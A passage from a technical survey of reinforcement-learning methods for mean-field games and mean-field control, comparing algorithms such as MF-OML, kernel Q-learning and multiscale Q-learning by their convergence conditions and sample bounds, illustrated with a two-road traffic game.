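### From a free choice of mean field to a single trajectory

The regularised Q-learning of Anahtarci and colleagues relies on a simulator of this kind and on a contraction. Yardim, Cayci and colleagues put its sample complexity at ε to the power −4|A|, where ε is the error and |A| is the number of actions. Halving the error then takes 256 times as many samples with two actions, and about a million times as many with five. The algorithm needs so many samples partly because it computes a new best response for every population it considers.

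Other methods follow a single agent along one uninterrupted trajectory. If the population is stationary and everyone uses the same policy, the share of time an agent spends in a state approaches the share of the population in that state. The agent can therefore estimate the mean field from its own history, as long as it keeps visiting every relevant state. *Oracle-free Reinforcement Learning in Mean-Field Games along a Single Sample Path* takes this approach under a contraction condition. Its algorithm needs about ε⁻⁴ steps and mixes a little uniform randomness into the policy to keep the agent exploring.

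These methods still control the population, although they do not reset the agent. Yardim, Cayci and colleagues point this out about the oracle-free method and about earlier work by Xie and colleagues (2021). The agent's rewards and next states have to reflect the algorithm's current estimate of the mean field, but a real population would not adjust to match that estimate.

The same is true of the method in Zhang, Chen and Di (2024), *Stochastic Semi-Gradient Descent for Learning Mean Field Games with Population-Aware Function Approximation*. After each step, the agent updates its Q-values and its estimate of the mean field together, at the same learning rate. Let x be the distance of the mean-field estimate from equilibrium and y the distance of the Q-values. Leaving out constants, the expected drift of each part away from equilibrium is at most

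- −x² + Lx(x + y) for the mean-field estimate,
- −y² + Ly(x + y) for the Q-values,

where L measures how strongly rewards, transitions and policies react to changes. If L = 0.2, x = 0.1 and y = 1, the upper bound is +0.012 for the mean-field estimate and −0.78 for the Q-values. The mean-field estimate may therefore get worse while the Q-values are still far off. But the sum of the two bounds is at most −(1 − 2L)(x² + y²), so the pair as a whole moves towards equilibrium whenever L is below 1/2.

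This again requires weak interaction. Under a more practical condition that allows policies without regularisation, Zhang, Chen and Di prove convergence only to a neighbourhood of the equilibrium. They also extend the method to continuous states by representing the mean field as a weighted combination of fixed distributions. If the game doesn't fit that form, some approximation error remains.

### N agents learning at once

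Yardim, Cayci and colleagues give up control of the crowd altogether. Their N agents play the finite game in one continuous run, and the algorithm can choose only the agents' policies. Each round has two steps:

1. The agents keep their policies fixed while the algorithm estimates Q-values from observed rewards and transitions. It waits several steps between corrections so that the population can settle.
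2. Each policy moves towards actions with higher Q-values. It maximises the expected Q-value plus a regularisation bonus, minus a penalty for moving far from the old policy.

With exact Q-values, one round shrinks the distance to the regularised equilibrium by a factor below

L/ρ + 1/(ηρ),

where ρ is the strength of the regulariser, η is the step size and L now stands for a constant that depends on the game. If L = 1, ρ = 2 and η = 10, the factor is below 0.55, and nine rounds bring the error under 0.01. If ρ is not greater than L, this bound does not give a contraction at any step size.

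Learning from a single run requires further conditions. Every policy must give every action at least some fixed positive probability, which an entropy bonus can ensure. The agents must also mix: from any starting position, each agent must have a positive chance of being in any given state after a fixed number of steps. Finally, the population must settle down under every fixed policy. The theorem guarantees this by requiring

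K_s/2 + K_a/2 + K_μ < 1,

where the three constants measure how much an agent's own state, its own action and the crowd can change the distribution of its next state.

The two-road game fails this test if we treat the road as the driver's state. A driver who can choose the next road outright has K_a = 2, so the sum is already 1. If drivers end up on the road they intended only 90% of the time, K_a is 1.6 and the condition holds.

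If a central controller gives every agent the same policy, the algorithm needs about ε⁻² steps, ignoring logarithmic factors, to bring the expected distance from the regularised equilibrium down to at most ε plus an error of order 1/√N. The controller needs data from only one agent.

The agents can also learn independently, each observing only its own states, actions and rewards, though they must still agree on when each round begins and ends. *Networked Communication for Decentralised Agents in Mean-Field Games* (2023) restates the guarantee that, in this case, every agent's policy again comes within ε plus order 1/√N of the regularised equilibrium. But the number of Q-value corrections per round rises to order 1/ε^(2 + a), where a ≥ 0 depends on the game and has no general upper limit.

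Independent agents need extra samples because they learn from different data and their policies drift apart. This disagreement makes their next estimates less accurate. If it grows by a constant factor in each round, it grows by a factor that is a power of 1/ε over the roughly log(1/ε) rounds the algorithm needs. The early estimates must be more accurate by the same factor to compensate.

The regularisation bias also remains, because ρ cannot fall to zero. Three of the four researchers later described the result for independent agents as having "strong regularization bias and poor sample complexity". *Mean-Field Games With Finitely Many Players* (2022) also studies independent learners in a finite population. Its agents converge to "subjective" equilibria, in which each agent does well by its own estimates. The paper gives no bound on the number of samples.

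### Drivers who learn alone

Independent learning does not need a contraction if agents dislike crowds. *A Variational Inequality Approach to Independent Learning in Static Mean-Field Games* (Yardim, Cayci and He, 2025) proves convergence guarantees for games without states, such as the two-road game. Each of N drivers chooses a road every day and observes noisy payoffs, without communicating with the others. A regulariser of strength τ stops the drivers' policies from drifting apart.

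If drivers learn the payoff of both roads each day, their expected exploitability after K days is of order

1/(τ²√K) + 1/(τ√N) + τ.

Stronger regularisation reduces the errors from limited data and from disagreement among the drivers, but it increases the bias τ. Even with unlimited data, the best compromise is τ = N^(−1/4), which leaves an exploitability of order N^(−1/4).

In practice a driver usually observes only the road it took. The bound then becomes, up to logarithms,

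N^(3/4)/√K + N^(−1/4).

The K-dependent term takes about N² days to fall to the level of the other term. For 1,000 drivers, that is a million days, or more than 2,700 years, ignoring constants. The remaining term is about 0.18, compared with about 0.03 for the 1/√N error of an exact mean-field equilibrium. In strongly monotone games, which include the two-road game, the remaining term improves to N^(−1/3), or 0.1 for 1,000 drivers. These are upper bounds, so actual learning may be much faster. The approach was also effective in the paper's experiments on city traffic and on Tor, an anonymity network whose two to three million users each choose an entry point.

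Yardim, Cayci and He knew of no guarantee for independent learners in finite-population monotone games with states. Potential games are another possible route. *Limit Theory for N-Player α-Potential Games* (2026) cites work by Jordan and Kamgarpour, also from 2026, on independent learning in partially observable potential games with decoupled transitions.

### Exploring without disturbing the crowd

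Coordinated learners do have guarantees in monotone games with states. In games on graphons, Zhang and colleagues pick a few players from an infinite population to explore while everyone else follows the current policy. The explorers are a negligible share of the population, so they can try any action without changing the mean field. The algorithm needs about ε⁻² policy updates of ε⁻² episodes each, or ε⁻⁴ episodes in total, to come within ε of the regularised equilibrium. The explorers must cover every state and action that other policies might reach. The bound on the estimation error is inversely proportional to the temperature, so halving the temperature requires roughly four times as many episodes per update to keep the same bound.

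In a finite population, each agent that explores changes the population distribution. *MF-OML* (Hu and Zhang, 2024) limits this effect by letting only one agent explore per episode. That agent acts uniformly at random while the other N − 1 follow the current policy, so exploration changes any population share by at most 1/N.

MF-OML applies to games with a finite horizon H. Agents must be interchangeable, rewards must be Lipschitz and satisfy Lasry–Lions monotonicity, and each agent's transitions must depend only on its own state and action. The agents may start in any fixed states. A central learner gives them their policies.

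When the model is known, the underlying method works directly with the shares d of the population in each state and action at each time. It lowers the shares of costly actions and then moves to the nearest d that the population could actually produce:

d ← projection of d − α(c(d) + ηd).

Here c(d) is the vector of costs, α is the step size, and ηd is a small added cost for crowding. The projection is a convex quadratic problem, which standard software can solve efficiently.

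In the two-road game, Hu and Zhang's formula gives a step size of exactly 1/2 with no added cost, and the update for the share on road A becomes

x ← x − ½(x − 5/8).

If everyone starts on A, the share on A goes from 1 to 0.813, 0.719 and 0.672, halving its distance from 5/8 with each update. In any strongly monotone game, the number of updates needed to reach ε grows only with log(1/ε). The added penalty makes a weakly monotone game strongly monotone, but leaves an exploitability of at most 2Hη. Reaching ε then takes on the order of ε⁻² log(1/ε) updates.

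MF-OML replaces the true rewards and transition probabilities with averages from the explorers' episodes. Update k uses k³ new episodes. The learner can reuse transition data from all earlier updates because transitions don't depend on the population, but it has to estimate the rewards afresh each time because the population has changed. Those reward estimates have three sources of error: the finite sample, the difference between N agents and a continuum, and the difference between the population the learner planned and the one its policy produces.

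### What the regret bounds guarantee

Hu and Zhang measure performance by Nash regret, which is the amount an agent could gain by deviating in each episode, averaged over all agents and summed over K episodes. It therefore includes losses from exploration. The table gives the bounds up to constant and logarithmic factors.

| | Strong monotonicity | Plain monotonicity |
|---|---|---|
| Nash regret over K episodes | K^(3/4) + K/N^(1/2) | K^(11/12) + K/N^(1/6) |
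| Average per episode | K^(−1/4) + N^(−1/2) | K^(−1/12) + N^(−1/6) |
| Increase in episodes that halves the learning error | 16 times | 4,096 times |
| Increase in agents that halves the population error | 4 times | 64 times |

More training reduces the learning error but not the population error, which vanishes only as N grows. In both columns the two errors are equal at about K = N², so training for much longer than that hardly improves the guarantee. With 100 agents, that is about 10,000 episodes.

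The bounds for plain monotonicity are much weaker because of the added cost η. A smaller η means less bias, but it also makes the update a weaker contraction, which magnifies estimation errors by a factor of order 1/η². The average regret is then roughly

η + (N^(−1/2) + K^(−1/4))/η².

Balancing η against the population error gives η = N^(−1/6), and balancing it against the learning error gives η = K^(−1/12). The algorithm uses the larger of the two.

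The guarantee may become informative only for very large populations. For a policy that is an exact mean-field equilibrium, Hu and Zhang also give an explicit bound on the gain from deviating in the finite game. In the two-road game, this bound is about 2.5/√N + 1/N. With eight drivers it is about 1.01, which is more than any driver could gain, while the actual gain is about 0.012. The bound falls below 0.1 only at around 650 drivers. Garrido-Merchán judges whether the limit is usable by the population size at which such guarantees become informative, and concludes that most current benchmarks fail this test.

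Exploration can also take many episodes. Hu and Zhang call MF-OML the first fully polynomial algorithm for finding approximate Nash equilibria beyond variants of zero-sum and potential games. But the stated bounds assume a constant minimum probability that a random explorer reaches any given reachable state and takes any given action there. That probability can shrink exponentially with the horizon. Suppose an agent can reach a state only by choosing correctly between two actions 19 times in a row. A random explorer reaches that state and then takes a particular action there about once in a million episodes.

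### MF-OML and MF-Q

Like MF-Q, MF-OML has finitely many agents learn from their own play, but it relies on the infinite-population limit.

| | MF-Q | MF-OML |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | May have different rewards | Interchangeable |
| Transitions | May depend on other agents' actions | Depend only on the agent's own state and action |
| Main condition | Every stage game in training has a global optimum or saddle point | Rewards are monotone in the population |
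| Object of the condition | Q-values that training produces | The original rewards |
| Stated result | Exact Nash values in the limit, with a gap in the proof | Approximate Nash equilibrium, with a rate and an error that vanishes as N grows |

Neither main condition implies the other. The two-road game is monotone but violates the stage-game condition. The reversed game, in which drivers prefer the busier road, is not monotone. It does have a global optimum, because everyone gets the highest possible reward when all drivers take road A.

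The eight drivers satisfy all of MF-OML's assumptions, yet its guarantee is of little use to them because the population is so small.

### Few samples, hard computation

A problem can need little data but a lot of computing. Suppose a learner knows that the true game is one of m candidate models and can run experiments that clearly distinguish any two of them. The number of observations it needs then grows only with log m, so going from a thousand candidates to a million doubles it.

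Hu and Zhang cite sample-complexity results for mean-field learning with a finite class of models that contains the true one. Huang and colleagues (2024) studied learning with function approximation but, according to Zhang, Chen and Di, assumed access to the population distribution instead of learning it.

A learner that has identified the right model still has to compute an equilibrium, which is PPAD-hard for arbitrary Lipschitz games even when the model is known exactly. A proof that a few samples are enough doesn't contradict the hardness results, because it can assume unlimited computing power.

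In the corridor, by contrast, an agent that knows the model can find the way through with very little computing by working backwards from the end. Without the model, a learner that explores at random may need millions of episodes. MF-OML's monotonicity assumption makes the equilibrium easy to compute, but it does not make distant states easier to reach.

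## Cooperative populations

In mean-field control, a central planner looks for the best policy for the population as a whole, even if an individual could gain by deviating.

In the two-road game, the planner chooses the share x on road A to minimise the average cost

C(x) = x · x + (1 − x)(5/4 − x) = 2x² − (9/4)x + 5/4.

The average cost is lowest at x = 9/16, where it is 79/128, or about 0.617, compared with 0.625 at the equilibrium x = 5/8. At the minimum, road A costs 9/16 and road B costs 11/16, so a driver on B could save 1/8 by switching. The planner keeps that driver on B because every extra car on A also delays the cars already there. With those delays included, an extra driver adds 2x to the total cost on A and 9/4 − 2x on B, and the two are equal at x = 9/16.

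### One decision-maker for the whole population

In a game with several steps, let μ be the distribution of agents over individual states. The planner's action is a prescription h, which gives the agents in each individual state a probability distribution over actions. Together, μ and h determine the average reward r(μ, h) and the next distribution Φ(μ, h). The result is an ordinary Markov decision process in which the state is a whole population. Gu, Guo and colleagues (2020), in *Mean-Field Controls with Q-learning for Cooperative MARL*, show that its optimal Q-function satisfies

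Q(μ, h) = r(μ, h) + γ max over h′ of Q(Φ(μ, h), h′).

The prescription has to cover every individual state because the next distribution depends on what agents in every state do. It also has to allow randomisation. The drivers in the two-road game all start in the same position, so a deterministic prescription would send them all down the same road, at a cost of at least 1 each.

The update on the right-hand side takes a maximum and discounts it, so it is a contraction with factor γ, as in single-agent Q-learning. The argument requires only bounded rewards, so it holds however strongly agents affect one another and whether they avoid crowds or seek them. When drivers prefer the busier road, the game has three equilibria, but the planner's single best choice is to send everyone to A, for a reward of 1 each.

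Cooperation provides this contraction even with a finite population. A planner could run Q-learning on the joint states and actions of N agents, and that update would contract in the same way. The obstacle is again the number of joint states and actions. As Gu and colleagues point out, the known sample bound for this approach is polynomial in (|S||A|)ᴺ, where |S| and |A| are the numbers of individual states and actions. The mean-field limit removes this dependence on N.

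### Where limits on the interaction return

The contraction guarantees a unique optimal Q-function, but a planner also needs a policy that attains it. To prove that one exists, Gu and colleagues assume that rewards and transitions are Lipschitz and that

γ(2L_P + 1) < 1,

where L_P measures how strongly the crowd affects transitions. At a discount factor of 0.95, L_P would have to be below about 0.026. Moving the entire population from one state to another could then shift less than 3% of the probability in anyone's next move.

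Existence does not need such a strong condition. In their 2024 work on major and minor agents, Cui and colleagues prove it for standard mean-field control assuming only continuity. The Bellman update maps continuous functions to continuous functions, and repeated updates converge uniformly. The optimal Q-function is therefore continuous, so it attains its maximum on the compact set of prescriptions.

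The smallness condition γ(2L_P + 1) < 1 keeps the total discounted error proportional to the initial error in the distribution. A small initial error can grow by a factor of 2L_P + 1 at each step, while discounting multiplies its weight by γ.

The same reasoning applies to finite populations. Gu and colleagues prove that a mean-field policy's average reward per agent differs from its value in the limit by at most a constant divided by √N, if

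γ(2L_P + 1)(1 + L_Π) < 1.

Here L_Π limits how strongly a policy may react to changes in the population distribution. With a discount factor of 0.95, L_Π must be below about 0.053 even if the distribution has no effect on transitions, so policies can hardly respond to it.

Without this condition, Cui and colleagues show that the optimal mean-field policy becomes nearly optimal as N grows if the model is continuous and all the policies considered share a Lipschitz constant, which can be of any size. They drop rewards so far in the future that discounting makes them negligible, then apply propagation of chaos to the remaining steps. Their proof gives no convergence rate for the total reward. Carmona and Laurière (2026), in *Mean Field Reinforcement Learning*, a monograph on mean-field control, warn that the rate depends on the quantity measured and on the model's dimension and assumptions.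 The average of a fixed bounded function over conditionally independent agents has an error of order 1/√N, but the distance between whole distributions can shrink more slowly.

These theorems compare policies that all agents share, with each agent randomising separately. A planner who can give each agent a different instruction may do better. If eight drivers each take A with probability 9/16, their expected average cost is about 0.679. The best shared probability for eight drivers is 4/7, which lowers the cost by only about 0.0001. But a planner who sends five specific drivers to A and the other three to B achieves 0.625. For N drivers, independent randomisation adds 63/(128N) to the infinite-population cost, so this disadvantage disappears as N grows. Cui and colleagues consider it plausible that mean-field solutions are nearly optimal among individual and joint policies in general, but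 note that few results establish this.

### Agents that do not blend into the crowd

Some cooperative systems include an agent whose influence does not fade as the population grows, such as a truck that carries a swarm of delivery drones. Cui and colleagues treat the truck as a "major" agent and the drones as "minor" ones. The planner's state combines the truck's state with the distribution of the drones. If the truck moves randomly, that distribution remains random even with infinitely many drones, because they all react to the same truck.

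The problem is still a Markov decision process with one decision-maker, and it has an optimal policy that does not change over time. However, the theorems for this extension assume that rewards and transitions are Lipschitz, not just continuous.

Cui and colleagues also train directly on a finite population, using a standard policy-gradient method to choose prescriptions. They prove that the gradient computed from N agents approaches the true mean-field gradient as N grows, if the policy and its gradient are smooth enough. This result covers the direction of each update but does not establish where training ends up.

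In tests with 20 minor agents, the mean-field method had the best average return on three of five problems. The comparison methods included two versions of the same learning algorithm that treat each agent separately. On a foraging task, the mean-field method scored about 1,479, against 804 for the better of those two. It did worse than both on moving a large object by forming a force field, and worse than one on keeping a formation around a moving leader.

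### The size of the planner's problem

Removing N makes the state space continuous, with a dimension that grows with the number of individual states. With ten individual states, rounding the share of agents in each state to a multiple of 1/10 gives 92,378 possible distributions, and rounding to a multiple of 1/20 gives about 10 million.

*Model-Free Mean-Field Reinforcement Learning* (Carmona, Laurière and Tan, 2019) uses a grid of this kind. After every step, its algorithm replaces the new distribution with a nearby grid point and updates a table that holds one Q-value for each pair of a grid point and a deterministic prescription. With ten states and two actions there are 2¹⁰ prescriptions, so the coarser grid requires about 95 million entries.

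Their convergence theorem covers shocks that affect the whole population at once. It requires Lipschitz rewards and population dynamics, suitable learning rates, and enough exploration to visit every entry. It also assumes that the optimal value is Lipschitz in the distribution. This assumption can implicitly limit the interaction further, because the usual proof of it relies on a condition like γ(2L_P + 1) < 1.

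Gu and colleagues allow randomised prescriptions and use interpolation. Their kernel Q-learning algorithm has two stages:

1. Choose a grid of pairs (μ, h) with spacing ε. Explore until the population has come within ε of every grid pair, and record the rewards and next distributions observed nearby.
2. Repeatedly apply the Bellman update at the grid points, estimating values between them by a weighted average of nearby ones.

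Without common shocks, the population moves deterministically in the limit, so one visit near each grid pair is enough. Ordinary Q-learning needs repeated visits to average out randomness. Interpolation does not magnify differences between Q-functions, so the second stage still contracts by a factor of γ. It therefore converges linearly, meaning each round removes a fixed fraction of the remaining error. At γ = 0.95, the error halves about every 14 rounds.

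The algorithm converges to the solution of the approximate problem on the grid. To bound this solution's distance from the true Q-function, Gu and colleagues assume γ(2L_P + 1) < 1. They also assume controllability, meaning the planner can steer any distribution close to any other within a limited number of steps. An epidemic in which recovered people stay immune would violate this assumption, because the planner cannot make them susceptible again.

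The published error bound contains ε multiplied by the Lipschitz constant of the interpolation weights. Each weight must fall to zero within a distance ε of its grid point, so that constant grows at least in proportion to 1/ε, and the bound does not shrink as the grid becomes finer. This is easy to fix, because the Q-function of the problem with gridded prescriptions is Lipschitz under the same assumptions. Comparing the algorithm's output directly with that function gives an error proportional to ε.

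The number of samples does not depend on N, but the number of prescriptions on the grid grows like (1/ε)^((|A| − 1)|S|). With ten states, two actions and ε = 0.1, the grid has on the order of 10¹⁰ prescriptions. The exploration bound raises the number of prescriptions to a power that depends on how many steps the planner needs to steer the population. In experiments on network congestion, the algorithm outperformed existing multi-agent methods with more than about 50 agents.

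### Gradients and learned models

Gradient ascent on the average reward doesn't need the grid, but it can end at a poor policy. When drivers prefer the busier road, the average reward is 2x² − (7/4)x + 3/4. Gradient ascent from any share below 7/16 leads to x = 0, where everyone earns 3/4 instead of the 1 they would earn at x = 1. The Bellman update avoids this outcome because it maximizes over all prescriptions, but that maximum can be difficult to compute.

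In the linear-quadratic case, gradient methods do reach the optimum. Suppose an agent's state x, its control u and the population mean m satisfy

x′ = ax + ām + bu + noise,

with costs that are quadratic in all three. We can split x into the mean m and the agent's deviation from it, x − m. The planner uses the policy u = −K(x − m) − Lm, where K controls the deviation and L controls the mean. Because deviations average to zero, the cost splits into one part that depends only on K and another that depends only on L. Each part is an ordinary single-agent control problem. The interaction ā affects only the second and can be large, as long as the initial policy has a finite cost.

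The cost C is not generally convex in K and L, but it satisfies a condition named after Polyak and Łojasiewicz:

C − C* ≤ c ‖∇C‖²,

where C* is the lowest possible cost and c is a constant. The gradient therefore cannot vanish anywhere except at the optimum. A small gradient step of size α reduces the cost by at least about (α/2)‖∇C‖², and hence removes at least a fraction α/(2c) of the remaining gap. Carmona and Laurière analyse this method with exact gradients, and also with gradients estimated from a simulator of either the mean-field limit or a finite population.

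Another way to reduce the amount of data is to learn a model of the dynamics. In *Efficient Model-Based Multi-Agent Mean-Field Reinforcement Learning*, Pásztor, Bogunovic and Krause (2021) propose an optimistic algorithm for problems with a finite horizon H. Before each episode, it finds all the dynamics consistent with the data so far, then chooses the policy that would earn the most reward under the most favourable of them. Either the policy does well and little reward is lost, or it does badly and the new data rule out the dynamics that made it look attractive.

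Pásztor and colleagues bound the regret, which is the reward lost over T episodes compared with always using the best policy. The bound is of order

β L_r (1 + L_π) Λ^(H − 1) √(H³ T I),

where Λ = 1 + 2(1 + L_π)(L_f + 2βL_σ). The constants L_r, L_π, L_f and L_σ measure how quickly the rewards, policies, true dynamics and estimated uncertainty can change. I measures how much uncertainty remains over the course of learning, and β sets the width of the confidence intervals. If I and β grow slowly enough with T, the average regret per episode goes to zero. The true dynamics must lie within the confidence intervals with high probability, and the theorem assumes that someone can solve the optimistic planning problem.

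The theorem allows interactions of any strength, but its bound grows exponentially with the horizon. In the paper's test, a population starts in the corner of one of four connected rooms and has about 20 steps to spread out evenly. There L_f is 1, so Λ is at least 3 and the exponential factor exceeds a billion. Even so, after 30 episodes the algorithm performed within 1% of a policy computed with known dynamics. A tabular Q-learning method had not matched that performance after 10 million episodes on a discrete version of the problem. The theorem does not strictly cover the test because the reward, the negative logarithm of the local population density, is not Lipschitz.

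### Localised training on networks

Localised training keeps the number of agents finite and allows them to differ, but it requires each agent to interact directly with only a few neighbours on a network. It is one of the cooperative methods that Cui and colleagues exempted from their complaint about strong assumptions in their 2022 survey. They cite 2020 work by Qu and others as an example of localised training.

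The idea is that influence takes time to travel. Suppose an agent's reward depends on its own state and action, its action depends on its own state, and its next state depends also on its immediate neighbours. A change k + 1 links away then cannot affect the agent's reward for the first k + 1 steps. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the change alters the agent's discounted total by at most

γ^(k + 1)/(1 − γ).

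Each agent can therefore learn a Q-function that depends only on agents within k links. The agents combine these local estimates to improve the shared objective. Carmona and Laurière describe the resulting local policies as approximating a stationary point of that objective, which is a weaker guarantee than global optimality.

How much this saves depends on the discount factor and the network. Guaranteeing an error below 1% of the largest possible total requires k = 6 when γ = 0.5. On a line of agents, each neighbourhood contains 13 agents. If each agent has two states and two actions, a neighbourhood has about 67 million combinations, however long the line is. At γ = 0.9, the same guarantee requires k = 43 and neighbourhoods of 87 agents, which is far too many for a table. When interactions are weak, influence can fade faster than this worst-case bound implies.

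Gu and colleagues point out that on a dense network the relevant neighbourhood may include nearly everyone. The two-road game is an extreme case, since every driver affects every other driver on the same road. Localised training saves nothing there, but mean-field control works well because the drivers are interchangeable.

### One learning rule, two solutions

Mean-field games and mean-field control differ in whether the population stays fixed when the representative agent considers a new policy. *Convergence of Multiscale Reinforcement Q-Learning Algorithms for Mean Field Game and Control* (Angiuli, Fouque and colleagues, 2024) reproduces this difference by changing the relative speed of two updates, one to the Q-values and one to the estimated population distribution.

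If the Q-values change much faster than the population estimate, they can settle while the population is almost constant. The agent learns a best response to that population, which then moves slowly towards the behaviour that response produces. Any resting point is approximately a mean-field equilibrium. If the population estimate changes much faster than the Q-values, the population adjusts to each new policy before the Q-values have changed much. The agent then learns what happens when everyone adopts the policy, which is the planner's problem.

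The learning rates can be 1/n^ω, where n is the number of visits to a state-action pair. To find an equilibrium, one could use ω = 0.6 for the Q-values and ω = 1 for the population. After 10,000 visits, the population's rate is 2.5% of the Q-values' rate, and the ratio keeps falling towards zero. Swapping the exponents gives the cooperative version. In both cases, the learning rates must also meet the MF-Q theorem's conditions on their sums.

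The proof showed that changing the ratio is not quite enough. In the cooperative problem, the Q-value of action a in state s must reflect the population distribution that would arise if everyone in state s took a. Each state-action pair therefore needs its own population estimate and simulated trajectory. Ten states and three actions require 30 of each. Angiuli and colleagues therefore present two algorithms, although an earlier version used only one.

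For the game, the convergence theorem makes further assumptions:

- Costs are bounded, and both costs and transitions are Lipschitz in the population.
- L_P is less than |S| times the smallest probability of moving from any state to any other. Every such move must therefore be possible in a single step, whatever the action and the crowd.
- When agents use a softmax response, the slow movement of the population has a single resting point, which it approaches from any start.

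The second assumption also limits the interaction. For example, if there are two states and an agent stays put with probability 0.9, L_P must be below 0.2. A contraction argument can establish the third assumption, but again only at high temperatures. Angiuli and colleagues therefore assume it directly and suggest other ways to verify it.

The proof that the limit also identifies an exact equilibrium assumes a clear gap between the best actions and the rest as the temperature falls. It also assumes a unique equilibrium in which agents divide their probability equally among all optimal actions. The two-road game has no such equilibrium. Both roads are optimal when 5/8 of the drivers take A, but an equal split would put only half of them there.

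The cooperative version requires a unique, deterministic optimal policy, with a single best action in every state. This also rules out the drivers' cooperative optimum, because the planner must send 9/16 of them one way and 7/16 the other.
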